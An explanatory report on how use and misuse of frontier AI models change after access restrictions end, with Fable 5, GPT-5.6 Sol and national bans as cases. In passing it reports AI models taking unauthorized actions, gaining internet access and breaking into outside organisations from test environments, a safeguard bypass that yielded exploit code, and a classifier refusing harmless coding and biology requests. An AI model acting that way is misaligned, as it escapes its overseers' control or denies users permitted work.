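# How the capabilities and misuse of frontier AI spread after access restrictions are lifted

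## What access restrictions are and what spreads when they end

Anthropic, a US AI developer, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on it. Access resumed on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the controls.

An access restriction is a rule or decision that temporarily stops some people from using an AI model or the inputs that go into one. Most such restrictions concern frontier models, the most capable of their day, because some users could do harm with them. The lifting date is when a restriction ends for a stated group of users. Forecasters then want to know how fast people take up the model, whether they could already have got the same capability elsewhere, and whether harm follows. The answers can differ widely for the same model.

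### Kinds of restriction

A developer can withhold a finished model or release it in stages. Anthropic delayed wide access to Mythos, the model line Fable comes from, by four months to strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian account of remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives February 2026 as the original date, which fits Fable's arrival in June. A developer can also replace a withheld model instead of releasing it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over doubts about whether it stayed within its authorisation, and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A forecast of what would follow the release of GPT-6.1 therefore could not have been tested.

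Vetted access goes only to organisations or people whom the developer or a government has approved. Before June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), Anthropic limited Mythos to organisations such as the US government because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that by November the company was giving more firms access, in the US and abroad.

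The 12 June restriction was a suspension by government order. The order covered foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. A national block instead closes a model to people in one country, either because that country's government demands it or because the developer will not serve the market. Location is easier to check than nationality, but users can route their connection through another country. Leakage is use that continues despite a restriction, and it makes the true drop in use smaller than the official one.

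The June order also shows why any statement that a restriction was lifted should specify for which users, since "after the restriction ended" could mean any of several dates. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported the first opening on 26 June. Fable 5 returned for the general public five days later, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over the remaining Glasswing partners.

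Limits on chips restrict the hardware needed to train and run AI models. Meta gives away the files for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, but *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running it takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost upwards of $200,000, not counting servers. Someone who can neither buy nor rent that hardware cannot run the model. Chip limits take effect slowly because the chips already in place keep working, and lifting the limits is also slow to have an effect because new chips have to arrive before anyone can train or serve a model on them.

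A pause in training delays the next model but leaves current users' access unchanged. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models that the company meant to deploy, with its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October but, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), disclosed this only on 23 October, so an outsider studying the effects would have dated the restart three weeks late. The end of a pause can also be partial. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic resumed most, but not all, of the work it had stopped.

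### Availability, adoption and misuse

Capability availability, adoption and misuse can each spread once a restriction ends. A capability is available if someone outside the developer can obtain a given level of performance from any source. Adoption occurs when a person or organisation starts using a model. Misuse means using a model to cause harm that its developer or the law forbids.

The Fable 5 suspension ended use of the model overnight but, on Anthropic's evidence, hardly made the capability that had alarmed the government scarcer. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same on other models. Many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce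 the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its tests covered only what was in Amazon's report. It rates Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If that is right, the suspension did remove the best source of those stronger skills, but only from the few partners who had access to it.

After 1 July, Fable 5 was on general sale but had few buyers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* examines the first month, using data from businesses whose spending Ramp manages. Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens (the units of text by which developers bill) that these businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of what they spent there. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp thinks Fable 5's true share was even lower, because the sample leans towards technology firms.

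Ramp blames the price, which was roughly double that of Sol. That is plausible, and Anthropic has since cut the price. But the data cannot separate the effect of price from two other possible causes. Some customers may have settled on another model during the suspension, and the safety classifier that Anthropic added before the return blocked harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, which is much of what businesses buy these models for. Solaiman and colleagues argue more generally that releasing a component only makes it available, and that who uses it depends on cost, technical skill and usefulness.

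Misuse can change independently of the number of users because it depends on few people. One skilled group may add far more of it than ten thousand new office users. Misuse is also harder to count. Amodei has said that Anthropic blocked suspected attempts to use its models for developing biological weapons, but a count of such blocks could rise either because there were more attempts or because detection improved. Some AI incidents also don't belong in the count. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations from test environments. No user had intended that harm, and restrictions on customers would not have prevented it.

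OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that generates text, in stages during 2019. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the stages as allowing time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) records complaints from much of the academic field that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so it no longer had sole control over the model's availability. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual cases. However, its partners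 at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its finding also covers only the nine months before the largest version became public.

### Open weights and distillation

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. If a model has open weights, anyone can download, run and modify it. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can identify users, limit how much they use it and block those who misuse it. The developer can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine, and it can't recall the copy. Lifting a restriction on a hosted model is therefore reversible, as events in June 2026 showed, but releasing the weights is not.

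Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so that the new model, usually smaller and cheaper, gains some of the original's abilities. Small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, can run on a personal computer. Amodei has said he does not see distillation as a serious commercial threat to Anthropic. He worries instead about a copy that gains dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

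Access restrictions also slow distillation, in which a developer copies a model by training another on its outputs. Every customer can collect some of those outputs, so the copying can start again when the restrictions are lifted. Restrictions do much less to stop a rival from training an equally capable model independently, and Ramp estimates that open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

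### Stocks, flows and the S-curve

Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 56.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI in October 2026, up 1 percentage point in a month. The 56.8% is a stock, a count at one moment. The 1 point is a flow, a change over a period. (Ramp calls the stock "adoption". In the terms used here it is the share of current users, because firms that stopped paying have dropped out of it.)

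The total number of users of a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, and levelling off as few potential users remain. The number of new users per period therefore rises and then falls. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, it peaks when the total reaches half its final level, after which the total keeps rising but more slowly. A decline in new users late in the curve is therefore expected with or without an access restriction.

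The month before, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* had suggested that businesses were already "at the top of the S-curve". Adoption was then 55.9%. On a logistic curve that ends at 100%, this is just past the steepest point and far from the top, so the suggestion is right only if adoption levels off not far above its present level. Monthly growth rose from 0.40 percentage points in August to 0.62 in September and 1 in October, which does not settle whether adoption is near its ceiling.

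A better yardstick than the raw flow is the rate among those who have not yet adopted:

rate = new adopters in the period ÷ non-adopters at its start

At the end of September, 44.1% of Ramp's businesses were not paying for AI. If adoption rises by 1 point in a month, about 2.3% of those businesses have started paying. This is a lower bound, because the gain is net of firms that stopped paying. The same gain would be a rate of 1.1% if only a tenth of firms had already adopted AI, and 10% if nine tenths had. The rate also depends on how many firms will ever pay for AI. If no more than 70% will, the remaining potential adopters were only 14.1% of businesses in September, and the monthly rate among them was about 7%.

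### What "accelerates" and "stabilises" mean

Adoption accelerates after a restriction is lifted if its weekly rate exceeds a baseline. The baseline can be either the rate in the weeks before the restriction or the counterfactual rate, an estimate of what the rate after the lifting would have been if the restriction had never existed. Suppose a model was gaining 2,000 new users a week before a suspension and gains 1,600 a week after it is lifted. Without the suspension, it would have been gaining only 1,200 a week by then because its market was filling up. Adoption has slowed relative to the earlier rate but accelerated relative to the counterfactual, so a forecast of acceleration can't be tested unless it specifies the baseline.

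The earlier rate is better for settling a bet because anyone can look it up, but only the counterfactual can show whether lifting a restriction caused a change. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion even over a few months. Ramp's monthly gain more than doubled between August and October, and Kharazian singles out SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the leader of October's growth. Someone who attributed that doubling to the lifting of a restriction at the end of September would have credited it with another company's sales.

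Returning users can also make adoption seem to accelerate when it hasn't. After a full suspension, the number of active users starts from zero, so it grows faster in the first weeks than in almost any earlier period. Most of that growth is old customers logging back in. A claim about acceleration should be based on first-time users, with returning users counted separately.

Use or misuse stabilises when the number of active users or cases stops changing. New people may still be arriving, as long as the same number leave. In practice the number always fluctuates, so a forecaster has to set a tolerance in advance, such as a change of less than 1% a week for four consecutive weeks. Misuse can stabilise at any level, whether 40 active cases or 4,000.

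### Four paths after lifting

A hypothetical model has 100,000 weekly users and is gaining 2,000 more each week when a regulator suspends it for ten weeks. Without the suspension, it would have had 120,000 weekly users by the end of that period. The table shows four ways its usage might change after the suspension is lifted, in thousands of weekly users.

| | 5 weeks after lifting | 10 weeks | 15 weeks |
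|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (no restriction) | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Return to the old level | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Full catch-up | 120 | 140 | 150 |
| Overshoot, then decline | 160 | 152 | 150 |
| Lasting loss to substitutes | 70 | 80 | 80 |

If a model's former users come back but the people who would have joined during the restriction do not, usage returns to its old level. By week 15 the model has 50,000 fewer users than it would have had without the restriction, though a press report would probably call this a full recovery. Catching up fully requires waiting demand, meaning people who decided to adopt the model during the restriction and do so once it ends. In this example the number of users never stabilises, because the number it would have had without the restriction is still rising.

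Usage can overshoot after a ban ends because the ban's publicity made people curious, or because of the terms on which the model returned. Anthropic, for example, let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, then charged for it through usage credits. An offer like this can make usage peak and then drop even if nobody's interest in the model has changed.

A loss of users is lasting when some of them move to another model and stay there. How common this is depends on how hard it is to switch. Ramp reports that companies find it increasingly easy to change models and that many pay for several at once. This makes it easy to leave during a suspension and just as easy to come back, so easy switching alone does not suggest a permanent loss.

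The scheme fits Fable 5 poorly. The model had been on sale for three days when the suspension began, so it had almost no earlier level of use to return to, and its path can only be judged against an estimate of what use would have been without the suspension. The paths also describe users of a single model. Misuse may follow a different path from use, and a capability available through open weights stays available as long as people keep copies and have the hardware to run them.

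## Estimate what the restriction held back

Forecasting what will happen when a restriction is lifted requires estimating how many people would be using the model without it, then finding out what those people are doing instead. Some get around the restriction (leakage), and some have switched to another model and may stay there (substitution). Some former users are going without and will come back. Others are waiting to use the model for the first time (waiting demand), and the rest have lost interest.

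Suppose a country blocks a model for ten weeks, and that without the block it would have had 120,000 users there by the end. A survey finds that 18,000 people still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Another 33,000 have settled on a rival, 45,000 former users intend to return, 12,000 newcomers are waiting and 12,000 have lost interest. When the block ends, the model should fairly soon have 75,000 users, or 63% of the 120,000, but only the 12,000 newcomers will be new adopters. The official count will overstate the rebound, because the 18,000 VPN users had appeared in another country's figures and will now seem to arrive all at once.

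In practice, these groups overlap, since a person can use a rival model while waiting for the restricted one. Forecasters can find evidence of leakage and substitution during the restriction, but until it is lifted, their only evidence that people intend to return comes from surveys and waiting lists.

### Two ways to estimate the counterfactual

An interrupted time series uses the model's own history. The forecaster fits a trend to use before the restriction, extends it, and takes the gap between that line and actual use as the effect:

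use in week t = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T) + error

Here a is the starting level, b is weekly growth before the restriction, T is the week the restriction begins, and D is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The coefficient c measures the immediate jump, and d measures the change in weekly growth. Without the terms in D, the equation reduces to a + b × t, which is the counterfactual. If a model had 100,000 users when a block began and was gaining 2,000 a week, the counterfactual five weeks later is 110,000 users, so an actual count of 30,000 is a shortfall of 80,000. A second pair of terms, starting at the lifting date, measures how much of the shortfall is recovered.

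The method needs several full weeks of data from before the restriction, because business use drops at weekends and a few days are too few to show a trend. The definition of "use" has to stay the same throughout. The method also requires that nothing else affecting use happens at the same time. This condition rarely holds in AI markets, where a rival may launch a model in any given week.

A comparison with unaffected users relaxes that last condition. The usual form is called difference-in-differences:

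effect = change among restricted users − change among unrestricted users

If activity falls by 3% in the blocked country and rises by 3% in a similar neighbour, the estimated effect is a loss of 6 percentage points. A rival's launch that affects both countries equally does not change the estimate. The method requires that activity in the two countries moved in parallel before the restriction, and that the restriction did not affect the neighbour. If no single country matches well, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries whose combined activity closely tracked the blocked country's before the restriction.

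Leakage makes the measured effect of a restriction smaller than its effect on the users who lost access. If a third of the blocked users carried on as before through a VPN, a measured loss of 6% across all blocked users means a loss of 9% among the rest.

### Why Fable 5 has no good baseline

Anthropic received the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not specify the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators saw the order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model.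 Earlier controls had covered chip shipments and transfers of weights. Nobody could therefore have estimated from past cases how long the suspension would last. It ended on 1 July, after a little under three weeks.

Anthropic kept selling its other models, including Opus 4.8, its next most capable general model, so Fable 5 customers could find a substitute without leaving Anthropic. Leakage was probably close to zero, because Fable 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic also switched it off in every country, so users couldn't regain access through a VPN.

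An interrupted time series would have to use data from just four days, Tuesday to Friday. Vercel, which runs a gateway that software teams use to send requests to many developers' models, covers that period in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Over those four days, Fable 5 rose to 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Nobody can extrapolate that launch-week rise over three weeks with any confidence.

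Other launches on the same gateway differ too much to supply a typical path. Daily volume for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, tripled between its launch week in July and the end of that month, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Volume for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, grew about fiftyfold in its first two weeks, from almost nothing. Both models cost far less than Fable 5.

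There is also no comparison group, because no customer kept general access to Fable 5. Use of Opus 4.8 can't serve as one, because people switching from Fable 5 would have increased it.

### What the OpenRouter figures for June can show

The most detailed public estimate of substitution comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where users send work to competing models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, grouped 446 models by developer and calculated each developer's share of prompt tokens, the text users send. The shares below are percentages.

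| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| Tencent | 13.6 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| All tokens (trillions) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

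Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 percentage points from the first week, while its volume rose by more than a fifth, from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. The post concludes that GLM took most of a 3.1-point loss, but it measures that loss from the second week, when Fable 5 launched.

Developers that no government had suspended also lost share. Between the second week and the fourth, Anthropic's share fell by 15% relative to its starting level, compared with 16% for Google, 20% for Tencent, 28% for MiniMax and 10% for DeepSeek. This comparison is crude because shares must add up to 100%, so any developer's gain means a loss for others. Still, Anthropic's decline looks ordinary for two weeks in which a popular newcomer arrived.

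GLM's rise from zero is partly an artefact, because the weekly shares fit the post's daily figures only if they count GLM-5.2 alone. Those daily figures show the previous version, GLM-5.1, at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which comes to 1.8% of the first week's total. With both versions included, GLM's share rose from roughly 1.3% in the second week to 7.2% in the fourth.

If the suspension had sent Fable 5's users to GLM, GLM's daily traffic should have risen from 13 June. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM handled 50 billion tokens, less than its earlier average. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Z.ai can't have built that model in response to an order four days old, though it did use the suspension in its publicity. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the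 company's statement that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". The launch clearly triggered the rise, but the timing doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 would have drawn fewer users if Fable 5 had still been on sale.

The same data give a rough upper limit on how much of GLM's growth came from work that moved from Anthropic. GLM gained about 1.9 trillion tokens a week between the second week and the fourth. If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share of 20.7%, it would have handled about 1 trillion more tokens in the fourth week than it did. If it had kept its first-week share of 19.1%, it would have handled about 0.5 trillion more. Even if all of those tokens went to GLM, they would account for between a quarter and a half of its gain. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the work must have gone to OpenAI and others.

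Chinese models had also been gaining share for months. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token*, cites a CNBC investigation that found they had accounted for at least 30% of OpenRouter's tokens every week since 8 February, against an average of 11% over the previous twelve months. Price is a likelier cause than the American restrictions on frontier models, which Park blames, because most of the shift happened before those restrictions existed. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens in June, according to Gordon, and Fable 5 cost $50. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) also gives cost as the simplest explanation, and reports that one start-up cut its bill for running models by 90% when it moved from Anthropic to DeepSeek.

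OpenRouter is also a poor sample of Anthropic's customers. *Model release exhaustion* (Tunguz, 2026) points out that OpenRouter's rankings exclude work that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. People who use a marketplace have already arranged to switch models easily, so they probably switch more than most customers do. One author compiled the June shares from this single platform, and they cover only weeks before access returned, so they can't show whether anyone came back.

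Measuring substitution properly requires following the same customers over time. For every team that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, a gateway could record which models the team used during the suspension and again eight weeks after the return. A team that moves to Opus 4.8 pays Anthropic less but remains its customer. A move to GLM-5.2 is temporary if it ends in July and lasting only if it continues in September. Market shares don't distinguish between these cases, and they also include customers who never used Fable 5.

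### Traffic after 1 July

Vercel has data from before and after the suspension. When Fable 5 came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that ran it in July had not used it before.

That conclusion is too strong. Teams had four days to try Fable 5 in June and thirty-one in July, so most July users would have been new even if every June user had returned. Suppose 1,000 teams used the model in June and nine in ten July teams were new. If 10,000 teams used it in July, all 1,000 June teams could have come back. If only 5,000 did, then 500 came back. Vercel publishes the proportion of July teams that were new but not the total for either month, so the rate of return is unknown. The new teams also include some that had been waiting for access, some that would have joined in July anyway, and some that heard of the model only because of the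 ban.

A model that only returned to its June volume in July lost share, because total volume on Vercel's gateway grew by 59% that month. Fable 5 did later reach 13.2% of all spending there, second only to Opus 4.8. That is about a fifth of what the gateway's customers spent on Anthropic, compared with the 11.4% that Ramp found among its own businesses. Neither figure is likely to hold for Anthropic's customers as a whole, since Vercel's customers are mostly software teams and Vercel values every request at list price.

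Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates the tokens that Anthropic served as a provider on OpenRouter from 1 July onwards. Anthropic's share on the first day was 6.8%, which isn't comparable with the 17.6% of late June because the June figure counts Claude models regardless of which provider served them. Anthropic's average fell by about a third during July, from about 405 billion tokens a day in the first week to 265 billion in the last. The series covers all of Anthropic's models together and has no data from before the suspension.

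Other measures of Anthropic's business rose in the same month. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, and Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose from 61% to 65%. A forecast that Anthropic would "recover" in July was therefore right or wrong depending on whether it meant paying customers, dollars or OpenRouter tokens.

### The model that came back was a different product

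Anthropic restored the same underlying model on 1 July with different safeguards and terms. The new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so some customers who paid for Fable 5 got the weaker Opus 4.8 for part of their work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints in the first days that coding was more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions.

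The billing terms changed repeatedly. At launch in June, Anthropic announced two weeks of unrestricted use for subscribers. When the model returned, the company cut this to one week at half the weekly allowance, followed by usage credits. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) gives the credit price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

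After protests online, Anthropic postponed the switch to credits from 8 July to 12 July and then to 19 July. The software developer Willison (2026) attributes the second extension to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Anthropic's original reason for the limits was a shortage of computing capacity. He writes in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) that the company included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans from 20 July, still capped at half of the allowance. Subscribers on the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans had to use credits and received a one-time credit of $100.

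Because of these changes, few people may use the model after it returns even if many were waiting for it. For example, if 1,000 people were waiting for the model as it stood on 12 June, but 250 of them will not pay for credits and 150 give up because the classifier interrupts their coding, 600 remain. A forecaster who estimates the waiting demand from usage after the return will put it at 600, and will then underestimate demand for the next model that returns on its old terms.

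The deadlines, by contrast, increased use. Willison writes that many people were losing sleep to make the most of Fable 5 before their access ended. Use in the first three weeks of July therefore includes some work that people would otherwise have done later or not at all. Data from that period alone can overstate lasting demand and understate how many people wanted the original product.

Anthropic could isolate the effect of billing using its own records. Until 19 July, Pro and Max subscribers had Fable 5 on the same percentage cap. The next day, the Pro plan stopped including it, while Max subscribers kept it. The change in Pro use minus the change in Max use estimates how much the move to credits reduced Pro use. The effect of Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, would cancel out if the model appealed equally to both groups. That is doubtful, because Max subscribers pay $100 or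 $200 a month and presumably use the models more heavily.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, restricted before its release

OpenAI restricted its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different way during the same weeks. It announced the model on 26 June but, at the government's request, gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations. The government approved customers one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). The public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

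Hardly anyone had used Sol before the restriction, so few customers were waiting to return to it. Demand from new customers built up during the 13 days, and OpenAI encouraged it by publishing benchmark results and prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and by promising general availability "in the coming weeks" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Customers therefore knew roughly what Sol would cost and that the wait would be short. During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic could say only that it hoped to restore access as soon as possible.

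Sol's share of the OpenAI tokens that businesses on Ramp bought in July was about four times Fable 5's share of their Anthropic tokens, but the two shares are of different totals. Sol's lead in revenue was much smaller. Ramp found that Fable 5 brought in about 75% as much as Sol in July. Sol was on public sale for only 23 days of the month and Fable 5 for all 31, so Fable 5 earned about 56% as much per day on sale.

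The lead can't measure the effect of the restrictions, because price could also explain it. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that businesses were trying to contain their spending on AI, and that Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 had overtaken Fable 5 in business spending since its launch in late July. The same article says that OpenAI's annualised revenue had jumped 35% in the quarter to date, spurred by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. A very good model at half the input price could have produced that growth with or without a 13-day wait.

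Sol's release also confounds the data on Fable 5, because from 9 July the effects of Fable 5's return are mixed with those of a cheaper rival's arrival. Only the data from 1 to 8 July avoid this problem, and that period includes a US public holiday and what subscribers believed was their last week of included use.

### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

National blocks provide a comparison group, which the Fable 5 suspension lacks. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and allowed it back in late April, after OpenAI responded to them. Users in neighbouring countries kept their access throughout.

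Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. This drop became the paper's headline result, but the other three measures of activity showed no significant change, and none of the four changed significantly for users who listed no organisation.

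Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and examines four working days on each side of the ban. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, while less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days of the ban. These results supersede the 50% fall reported in the earlier paper.

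*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used a longer window and reached a third result. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced code production by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, reviewing and discussion of other people's code rose by 9.6%. *Beyond Code* argues that a few days are too short to pick up effects on projects that run for weeks. Its findings also suggest that lifting a ban doesn't simply reverse the effects of imposing it, since the gain appeared in a different activity from the losses.

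Leakage affects all three studies, because people can get around a restriction. For the 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic Italy built from other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, searches for VPNs were 52 points higher in the real Italy on Google's 0–100 index. The gap faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about a tenth over the week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

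These figures show that some Italians looked for a way round the ban, but they don't measure how many found one. A search index doesn't count people, and a 10% rise in Tor bridge users could be a small number of people. If people stopped searching after three days, they may have found a way round the ban or given up. Italians could also have switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology and stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs and other models could have distorted their results and concluded that any distortion was unlikely to be material. If they are right, either few people got round the ban or switched tools, or the true effect of losing access was not much larger than 6.4%.

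Forecasters would most like to know how fast ChatGPT's audience in Italy returned after the ban, but this is unknown, even though the ban is probably the best-studied AI ban. The studies measure programmers' work, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a count of its Italian users before, during or after the ban.

### DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025

South Korea's restriction stopped new installations but left existing ones alone. PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that DeepSeek removed its apps from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's app stores on the evening of 15 February 2025 and agreed to strengthen its privacy protections before a relaunch. An official of the country's privacy commission advised people who already had the app to delete it or avoid entering personal information, which implies the app still worked.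 With no new installations, the number of users would shrink only as people chose to leave.

About 1.2 million people in South Korea used DeepSeek on smartphones before the block, according to an estimate by the research firm Wiseapp Retail, cited in Value The Markets' *Downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps paused in South Korea over privacy concerns*. The commission had no estimate of its own. Downloads resumed on 28 April, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). There seems to be no comparable public count from the ten-week block or afterwards to show how use changed.

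Even a count of downloads from May 2025 would be hard to interpret, because it would combine newcomers who had waited with former users who had deleted the app on the commission's advice and were reinstalling it. It would miss people who had kept the app and those whose employers still blocked DeepSeek, as many Korean companies and government agencies had independently chosen to do. DeepSeek, like Fable 5, had also changed by the time it returned. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company revised its privacy policy, released a Korean-language version and accepted some of the government's recommendations. Those changes could have attracted people put off by the original terms, so a high count would not have proved that the block had held back much demand.

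## Model how users return: the Bass model with a waiting list

Public counts of users returning after a restriction are scarce, so a forecaster needs a model of how people adopt. The usual choice is the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of household goods such as air conditioners. To use it here, the forecaster needs to add a waiting list for people who decide to adopt while they can't get access.

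### The Bass model

In the Bass model, people adopt a product for two reasons. Some respond to advertising, news and other outside influences, at a rate p. Others respond to people who have already adopted, and this influence grows with the number of adopters. If F is the share of the final market that has adopted, the rate among those who have not is p + qF. They make up 1 − F of the market, so F grows at

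dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The final market, m, is the number of people who will ever adopt. It doesn't appear in the equation because F is the share of those people who have adopted so far. The number of adopters is m × F.

To solve the equation, collect the terms in F on one side and integrate from F = 0 at launch. This gives

(p + qF) / (1 − F) = p × e^((p + q)t)

and, after rearranging,

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p + q)t))

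Both p and q are rates, so their values mean nothing without a unit of time. *Innovation Diffusion in the Presence of Supply Restrictions* (Jain, Mahajan and Muller, 1991) uses p = 0.017 and q = 0.335 a year, close to the averages for the eleven household products that Bass studied. The example in this section uses p = 0.02 and q = 0.3 a week, which makes adoption about fifty times faster. The weekly values are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any AI model.

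With these values, F reaches 0.14 after four weeks, or 140,000 people in a final market of one million. Existing adopters then contribute 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042 to the weekly rate, twice as much as outside influence. New adoption peaks at ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 8.5 weeks, when F is 0.47 and 8.5% of the final market adopts per week. By week 12, F is 0.74 and weekly adoption has fallen to 6.3% of the final market.

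### Adding a waiting list

The basic Bass model assumes that anyone who decides to adopt can do so immediately. Jain and colleagues add a waiting list between applying and adopting. Applicants become adopters at a rate c, so the average wait is 1/c. A complete closure sets c to zero, and reopening with enough capacity for everyone makes c so large that all applicants get in at once.

Ho, Savin and Terwiesch (2002), in *Managing Demand and Sales Dynamics in New Product Diffusion Under Supply Constraint*, let people give up. They divide everyone who has decided to adopt (D) into those who have the product, those who are waiting and those who have cancelled. Only people who have the product influence others, so the share that has decided grows at

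dD/dt = (p + qF)(1 − D)

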